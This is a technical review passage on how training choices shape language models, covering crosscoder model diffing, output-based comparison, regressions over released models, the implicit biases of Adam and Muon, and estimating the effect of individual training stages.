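Model diffing compares the internal representations of two trained models to find what differs between them. It needs no retraining of the models, so researchers can use it on models of a more realistic size. The usual tool is a crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. When a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models at once and approximates both models' activations on the same text by

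$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^B.$$

Both models share the strength $z_i$ of feature $i$, but each has its own direction for it, $d_i^A$ or $d_i^B$. Training keeps only a few features active at a time, which is meant to make each one represent a single recognizable concept. If $d_i^A$ is long and $d_i^B$ is close to zero, the feature appears to belong only to model $A$.

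A limited dictionary is a problem because it favors shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature incurs twice the sparsity penalty but reduces the error for both models, so its net benefit is double that of an exclusive one. In their simulations, when dictionary space was scarce, exclusive features had to be active more often to be included. This fits their findings in real models, where many exclusive features responded to seemingly unrelated texts and were hard to interpret.

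A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and label a shared concept as exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace this to the original penalty on the length of the directions. If a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the penalty can shrink the base model's direction to zero, or the crosscoder may represent the base model's version with a combination of other features. To detect both problems, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations.

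On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the original crosscoder found 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat version, but most failed this test. Minder and colleagues then used a variant, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and has no direct penalty on length. Most of its chat-only features passed, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of refusal.

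To test whether these features affect behavior, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the two models' next-word predictions, while the other half closed 6%. But over full answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to capture closed slightly more of the gap than all its features together, so the crosscoder misses much of what chat training changed.

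Because the chat model in that comparison started from the base model, any difference between them comes from the chat training as a whole, including its data. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, studied the harder case of unrelated models. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features for model $A$, features for model $B$ and shared features. A feature reserved for $A$ is not used to reconstruct $B$, so training does not push it toward being shared.

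They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reserving 5% of the features for one model or the other. Qwen's features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with Deepseek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and found a ChatGPT identity feature and a copyright-refusal feature in GPT-OSS, and another Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so finding the feature there is hardly an independent replication.

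Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the main features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the activations while the model writes. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the party feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, the feature had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none when they translated it into Llama's activations. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it removed refusals, but the model then mostly made up the copyrighted text instead of reciting it.

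These examples are successes, but Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features in the reserved sections do not capture meaningful differences in behavior. On artificial data with known answers, the dedicated version found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally also produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, since a later check can remove false positives but can't recover a missed feature. Results also varied with the crosscoder's random seed. The broad party feature appeared in all three runs, while the American exceptionalism feature appeared in two.

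Hypotheses also partly guided the search. Jiralerspong and Bricken picked out potentially concerning features from automatic descriptions, and earlier work had led them to expect the political ones. The copyright feature is a better example of a discovery because they had not known about that difference.

None of this shows why the models differ. Llama and Qwen have different pretraining data, architectures and training recipes. Qwen's political slant could come from its web text, from example answers or from rewards during reinforcement learning, and the crosscoder would find the same feature in each case. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features come from. They also point out that an exclusive feature reflects how a model represents information, so Llama may well encode the party's positions without having a matching direction for them.

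A crosscoder could help identify the cause of a difference if the two models differed in only one choice. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) comes close to this by comparing two small language models trained on the same billion tokens. One was dense, using all its parameters on every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Both used the same number of parameters per token, but the mixture of experts had an extra training objective to spread work among its experts. The crosscoder found 3,226 features exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts and 18,940 shared.

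Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that mixtures of experts learn fewer, more specialized features, but their evidence is too weak to support this. They did not check what the features meant, and some of the "shared" features pointed in opposite directions in the two models. They also did not compare two dense models trained with different seeds, which would show how many features are exclusive to one model when the architecture is the same.

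### Comparing answers instead of activations

Crosscoders require access to a model's internals, and it isn't clear that they reveal much more than a careful reading of the models' answers would. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped these into general hypotheses and tested them on new prompts. This simple method worked about as well as one that passes the answers through a sparse dictionary. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

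Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* goes further by letting an AI agent write its own prompts to look for differences. The agent reported, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often adds suicide-helpline details when refusing requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offers them only when the user mentions self-harm. The researchers also gave the agent two identical models, a control that crosscoder studies would benefit from too, and it rarely reported a difference.

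Both approaches missed the intended behavior of a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. They found side effects of the fine-tuning instead, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to their prompts. A method that examines the model's internals might have detected it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update before release. That is plausible, though comparing outputs might have been enough, since flattery is visible in the answers. Either method would have linked the sycophancy only to the update as a whole, so OpenAI would still have had to find out whether the thumbs-up signal, memory or something else was responsible.

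### Regression across released models

When two models differ in several design choices at once, comparing them can't show which choice caused a difference in behavior, but a statistical analysis of many released models might. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 open base models (models with pretraining only), ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's architecture and the makeup of its training data. Because many developers don't publish the makeup of their data, the researchers also had each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt, then classified the texts as web-like, code-like and so on.

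They then trained a regression model based on decision trees to predict benchmark scores, first from scale alone (the number of parameters and training tokens) and then with the other features added. Adding them reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28% in relative terms. The largest reduction was on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it fell from 4.0 to 3.5 when the prompt included five examples. Liu and colleagues added features only if they lowered the error, which may make the larger regression look slightly better than it is.

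SHAP values, which apply the Shapley value to the output of a predictive model, were used to measure how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Scale mattered most, followed by data. A larger share of code in the pretraining data went with better programming scores but, above roughly 20–25%, also with worse scores on language tasks. Architectural choices unrelated to scale had minor effects, although the type of normalization and the method of encoding word order mattered on some benchmarks. However, SHAP values divide credit for a prediction and don't establish what caused the scores. If developers who choose a newer architecture also tend to use better data, the regression can credit one with the effect of the other.

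Publication bias is another worry, because developers are more likely to release and advertise an architecture that did well. Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of each architectural choice on each benchmark, controlling for scale. They then applied PET-PEESE, a standard meta-analysis correction that adjusts for any tendency of noisier estimates to be larger. The corrected effects on accuracy, where 1 is a perfect score, were about +0.015 for rotary position encoding, +0.023 for RMSNorm (a simpler form of normalization) and +0.034 for grouped-query attention, with more uncertainty about the last.

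Liu and colleagues call these effects small, and they are small compared with the effect of scale. But if they are real, a gain of 2 or 3 points is about as large as many published architectural improvements and the variation between seeds that Allen-Zhu found. The estimates might be too high, because all three choices are common in recent models, which also tend to have better data. The correction also can't account for architectures that performed so badly that nobody released them, and those would be the best evidence that architecture matters.

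Liu and colleagues tested some of their findings by pretraining new 460-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, varying the share of code or web text. The results largely agreed with the regression. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% was a good compromise between language and programming. The regression had also linked web text to worse scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Accuracy in the new models followed that pattern, but a loss-based measure was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. These runs varied only the data mix, so the finding about architecture still rests on correlation.

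That finding is also too narrow to show that architecture hardly matters. The study excluded mixture-of-experts models and non-transformers, so it compares fairly similar designs. It measures benchmark scores, which can stay nearly the same while behavior changes. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, for example, replacing softmax removed most attention sinks but barely affected the loss. The database also has few details about optimization, so the regression provides little evidence about the effects of optimizers, learning rates or batch sizes.

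## Evidence from the course of training

Retraining and comparing models can show that a training choice changes a model, but not how. Some explanations come from mathematically predicting what an optimizer will do in models simple enough to solve. Others come from recording a single training run and estimating how much each part of it contributed to the final model.

### The solution an optimizer approaches

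A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a positive or negative label from the sign of the total. Data are linearly separable if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling those weights changes none of the predictions but lowers the logistic loss, a standard measure of error. On such data, training therefore makes the weights grow without limit, but the predictions depend only on the weights' direction. Many directions fit the data perfectly, and the optimizer determines which one training approaches.

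The *margin* of a set of weights $w$ is

$$\gamma(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)}{\|w\|},$$

where $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1) and $\|w\|$ is the size of the weights. It is the score of the least clearly classified example, relative to that size. The L2 norm measures size as ordinary length, and the L∞ norm as the largest single weight.

In 2018 Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a small enough constant learning rate approaches the largest L2 margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the largest L∞ margin instead. The theorem requires a learning rate that falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite.

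For example, a linear classifier might be trained on a single point, (1, 0.5), with a positive label. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 0.5), so gradient descent moves the first weight twice as far as the second and weights the features 2 to 1. Adam divides each weight's gradient by an average of its recent size, which cancels the difference, so it weights them 1 to 1. Both classifiers get the training point right, but on a new input, (1, −1.5), the one trained with gradient descent gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and predicts positive, while the one trained with Adam gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and predicts negative.

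*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended the Adam result to networks in which multiplying all parameters by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. If the learning rate decays suitably and the direction of the parameters converges with a positive margin, Adam's final direction satisfies the standard local conditions for a maximum of the L∞ margin, though another direction may have a larger margin. The theorem requires a smooth network, which rules out the common ReLU activation unless a further assumption holds.

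One experiment used two-layer networks trained to tell even digits from odd ones, with ten seeds per optimizer. A normalized form of gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, while Adam and a related optimizer that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient reached the largest L∞ margins. The same pattern appeared with ReLU activations.

These results omit the small constant that Adam, as used in practice, adds to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero. If training continues long enough, the gradients become tiny compared with this constant, and Adam's update becomes nearly proportional to the gradient. An earlier analysis that kept the constant found a bias toward the L2 margin. Gronich and Vardi argue that the constant is usually negligible because real training stops well before that point.

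The margin Adam maximizes can also depend on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam provably approaches the largest L2 margin when it uses one example per step. The claim that Adam approaches the largest L∞ margin is therefore about full-batch Adam with a negligible stability constant.

### The margin that Muon maximizes

Muon averages the recent gradients of a whole weight matrix $W$ and decomposes the result into directions and strengths:

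$$G_t = \mu G_{t-1} + \nabla L(W_t) = USV^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, UV^\top.$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ hold the directions, $S$ holds their strengths (the singular values), and $\mu$ controls how long past gradients affect the update. Muon drops $S$, so it takes an equally large step in every direction, much as Adam takes steps of similar size for individual weights. With this exact update, Muon tends toward the largest margin measured by the spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value). Fan and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in 2025, and Gronich and Vardi proved a version for smooth networks under the conditions above.

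Computing the exact decomposition at every step would take a lot of compute. Muon instead divides $G$ by its overall size plus a small constant, then applies a polynomial to it five times, which pushes the singular values toward 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that this shortcut changes the solution that training reaches. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the polynomial multiplies it by a fixed number, and Muon follows nearly the same path as gradient descent. In linear classification, it ends at the solution with the largest L2 margin.

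In their illustration, which resembles the example above, the single data point is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Exact Muon weights the two directions equally, and gradient descent weights them 2 to 1. Practical Muon also ends at 2 to 1 if run long enough. Removing the constant does not reliably restore the spectral margin, because a fixed number of polynomial steps can lead to a direction that maximizes neither margin.

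This correction may matter little for real networks. With Muon's default constant of $10^{-7}$ and five polynomial steps, the theorem for logistic loss without momentum applies only to learning rates below about $10^{-9}$ when the largest example has length 1. Practical learning rates are far larger, so the theorem does not cover them. Still, the theorem shows that a claim about an optimizer's bias can depend on a constant that developers treat as a numerical safeguard.

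### The order in which patterns are learned

Most training stops long before such limits, so the order in which a model learns may matter more than where it would end up. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple or strong patterns first and others later or not at all. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) develops its theory for a two-layer linear network, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, trained to minimize squared error. A pattern is a direction in the input that predicts a direction in the output, and its strength $s$ is the corresponding singular value of the correlation between inputs and outputs.

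The theorems assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, tiny starting weights aligned with the patterns, and gradients computed on the full dataset. Let $\sigma(t)$ be how much of a pattern the network has learned by time $t$. Under gradient descent,

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s - \sigma),$$

so learning is slow at first, then rapid, and takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$. Under a simplified Muon with exact decomposition and no momentum,

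$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s),$$

so a pattern takes time $\sqrt{s}$.

Suppose two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, and gradient descent starts with 0.001 of each. By time 2, it has learned more than 99% of the strong pattern but only about 5% of the weak one. Simplified Muon learns both at the same speed, so by time 1 it has learned all of the weak pattern and a quarter of the strong one. It finishes the strong pattern at time 2. The two optimizers' time units aren't comparable, but Muon finishes the patterns in the opposite order. Both optimizers eventually learn the same function in this setting, so they differ in what the network has learned if training stops early.

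*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) derives the same loss of sequential learning for deeper linear networks, but disputes that Muon simply has less preference for simple solutions. A network's starting weights can contain traces of patterns that the data don't support. Idealized Muon removes these traces completely in finite time, while gradient descent only shrinks them more and more slowly. Shampoo starts out like gradient descent, then lets weak patterns catch up while making established ones harder to remove. This might help explain why Shampoo forgot less in Pascanu and colleagues' tests, although the theory covers only a single task.

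The larger correction is that noise from small batches can make Muon learn stronger patterns first again. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows this in a linear model, where Muon's step for each pattern depends only on the sign of the remaining error, so errors of 4 and 1 produce equal steps. With random noise of standard deviation 10, the sign is often wrong, but less often for the larger error. The average steps fall to about 0.31 and 0.08 of the noiseless step, which is almost proportional to the errors, as in gradient descent. In the limit of large noise, a two-layer network learns a pattern of strength 4 in half the time it needs for one of strength 1.

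Jacobs and Burkholz also found that smaller batches gave Muon-trained vision and language models representations with lower effective rank. This fits the theory, though lower rank alone doesn't show that the models learned patterns in a particular order.

### Effects on generalization

In one experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a single bright pixel to every handwritten digit from MNIST, and the pixel's position also indicated the label. They trained one small convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and another with Muon, choosing the learning rate separately for each. They then showed both networks images in which the digit and the pixel indicated different labels. The SGD network mostly classified these images by the digit, and the Muon network mostly by the pixel. A simple classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so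 the optimizer had changed how much each network relied on a feature rather than whether it represented it.

Whether SGD or Muon did better depended on the pixel's brightness. With a faint pixel, SGD reached higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, because the digit was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. With a bright pixel, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. This experiment suggests that the result depends on whether the spurious feature is the stronger one, whereas earlier studies had reported that Adam and Muon cope better with spurious features than SGD does.

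The routing experiment tested whether a network finds structure shared between tasks. The network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, each with its own layer, and one shared hidden layer. The task was always to turn the numbers 1 to 4 into the same four vectors, but each source encoded the numbers differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs. The networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fit the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave correct outputs for the other 35 pairs.

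A plausible mechanism is that a component that serves many combinations receives a larger gradient, so SGD learns it sooner than a component that serves only one. Muon's equal steps would remove that advantage. The hidden layer trained with SGD had an effective rank of about 4, which matches the task, while Muon's was much higher.

The transformer experiment used sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. A two-layer attention-only model was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on continuing sequences with steps of −2. It did nearly as well on these as on steps of 2 when trained with SGD, but poorly when trained with Muon. SGD's advantage disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization, added the usual feed-forward layers or made the attention heads smaller. The first three are standard in language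 models, so this experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to generalize better in them.

Another test fits the proposed explanation better. AdamW also failed on the unseen step size, but it did better when the researchers imposed a sequence on learning by letting the model's weights start learning one group at a time. Its success with this method varied greatly with the learning rate. Presenting the training data in stages did not help Muon.

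All three experiments trained on batches rather than the full dataset, so batch noise did not remove the differences between optimizers. The MNIST network, for example, used batches of 64 images. A sweep of batch sizes could show whether smaller batches would have narrowed the gap.

Two optimizers can also appear to learn different things at a given step because one has made more progress. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training settings at equal training loss. Most effects of the learning rate disappeared, but the strength of Adam-style scaling still affected how updates were divided among parameters. Part of this effect is automatic, because the scaling directly sets those proportions. The learning rate can still affect other behavior at equal loss, as it did in *Forgetting in Language Models*.

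### Estimating the effect of a training stage

The same question about cause arises for a model that someone has already trained. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2026), Zhang, Du and colleagues estimate how its behavior would differ if one stage of training had not happened. For a stage $S$, they define the effect as

$$\tau_S = f(\theta_K) - f(\theta_K^{-S}),$$

where $\theta_K$ are the final parameters, $\theta_K^{-S}$ are the parameters that training would have produced without the stage, and $f$ measures the behavior.

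Subtracting the stage's updates from the final parameters would give the wrong answer. Without those updates, every later step would have started from a different point and had a different gradient. For ordinary SGD, a small difference $w_k$ between the two runs changes at each later step by approximately

$$w_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\,w_k,$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate and the Hessian $H_k$ describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step multiplies the difference by 0.8, and about 11% remains after ten steps. With a curvature of −2, each step multiplies it by 1.2, and it grows sixfold.

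Zhang and colleagues use a larger matrix that also tracks momentum and weight decay. They carry the effect of each skipped update through to the end of training, add up the results for the stage, and multiply the sum by the gradient of $f$ at the final parameters. Only the last step depends on the behavior, so a developer who notices a new problem after training can reuse the earlier calculations.

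To check the estimates, they retrained models with a stage skipped. On MNIST the correlation between estimated and actual effects averaged about 0.95 across five tests. The results on harder tasks varied more:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair color in photographs of faces) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (toxicity of online comments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
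| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

A high correlation means the method can distinguish which test examples a stage affected more, but its estimates could still all be too large or too small. The retraining also reset the optimizer's state and learning-rate schedule after a skipped stage, so it did not exactly reproduce the situation the formula describes.

The researchers also used the method to find parts of training that encouraged a spurious correlation. In CelebA, hair color is correlated with gender. They divided a training run into ten parts. When they retrained without the two parts that had the largest estimated effect on predicting gender, the average log-likelihood of the gender label fell by 0.113. Skipping the part with the most negative estimate raised it by 0.086. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but they don't show that skipping those parts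 would make a better hair-color classifier.

### How errors grow

The estimate assumes that the actual run and the hypothetical one stay close together. Zhang and colleagues prove that its error is at most

$$\frac{C D_S^2}{2}\, e^{2\eta\Lambda n},$$

where $D_S$ is the combined size of the stage's immediate effects, $n$ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, $\eta$ is the largest learning rate, $\Lambda$ measures how unstable training is, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the loss and the behavior. If $\eta = 0.001$ and $\Lambda = 1$, the exponential factor is about 7 with 1,000 steps remaining and about 22,000 with 5,000.

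This is an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. The CelebA correlations improve for later stages, as the bound suggests, but the X-ray correlation is lowest for the last stage. The bound gives the least assurance about pretraining, which comes first and usually changes the model most.

Even a perfect estimate would measure only the effect of skipping a stage, which removes the stage's data along with its training method. This is narrower than a comparison of two learning algorithms. The estimate cannot show what another optimizer would have done, since changing the optimizer would change every step of the run. It also applies to only one run, and behavior can vary between seeds. For the GPT-4o update, an estimate of reinforcement learning's effect would not show how much of that effect came from the thumbs-up signal. The calculation also keeps later training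 batches fixed, which is unrealistic for reinforcement learning.

The derivation is for SGD with momentum, but most language models train with AdamW. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such a mismatch matters for a closely related method, which estimates the effect of removing one training example from one update. For models trained with AdamW, it compares the usual SGD formula with a new one that follows AdamW's actual updates. The table gives the rank correlation between each formula's estimates and the results of retraining, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

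| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network on MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Basing the estimates on the right optimizer improved them in every case, but they were still poor at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as a linear function of small changes. As in the bound for stages, this error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left. The AdamW formula covers the removal of single examples. Skipping a whole stage is a much larger change, so the linear approximation could be less accurate there.

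Deng and colleagues also derived a method for predicting which estimates will have large errors, using only information from the original run. On small MNIST networks, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. If this carries over to language models, developers could identify unreliable estimates without retraining.
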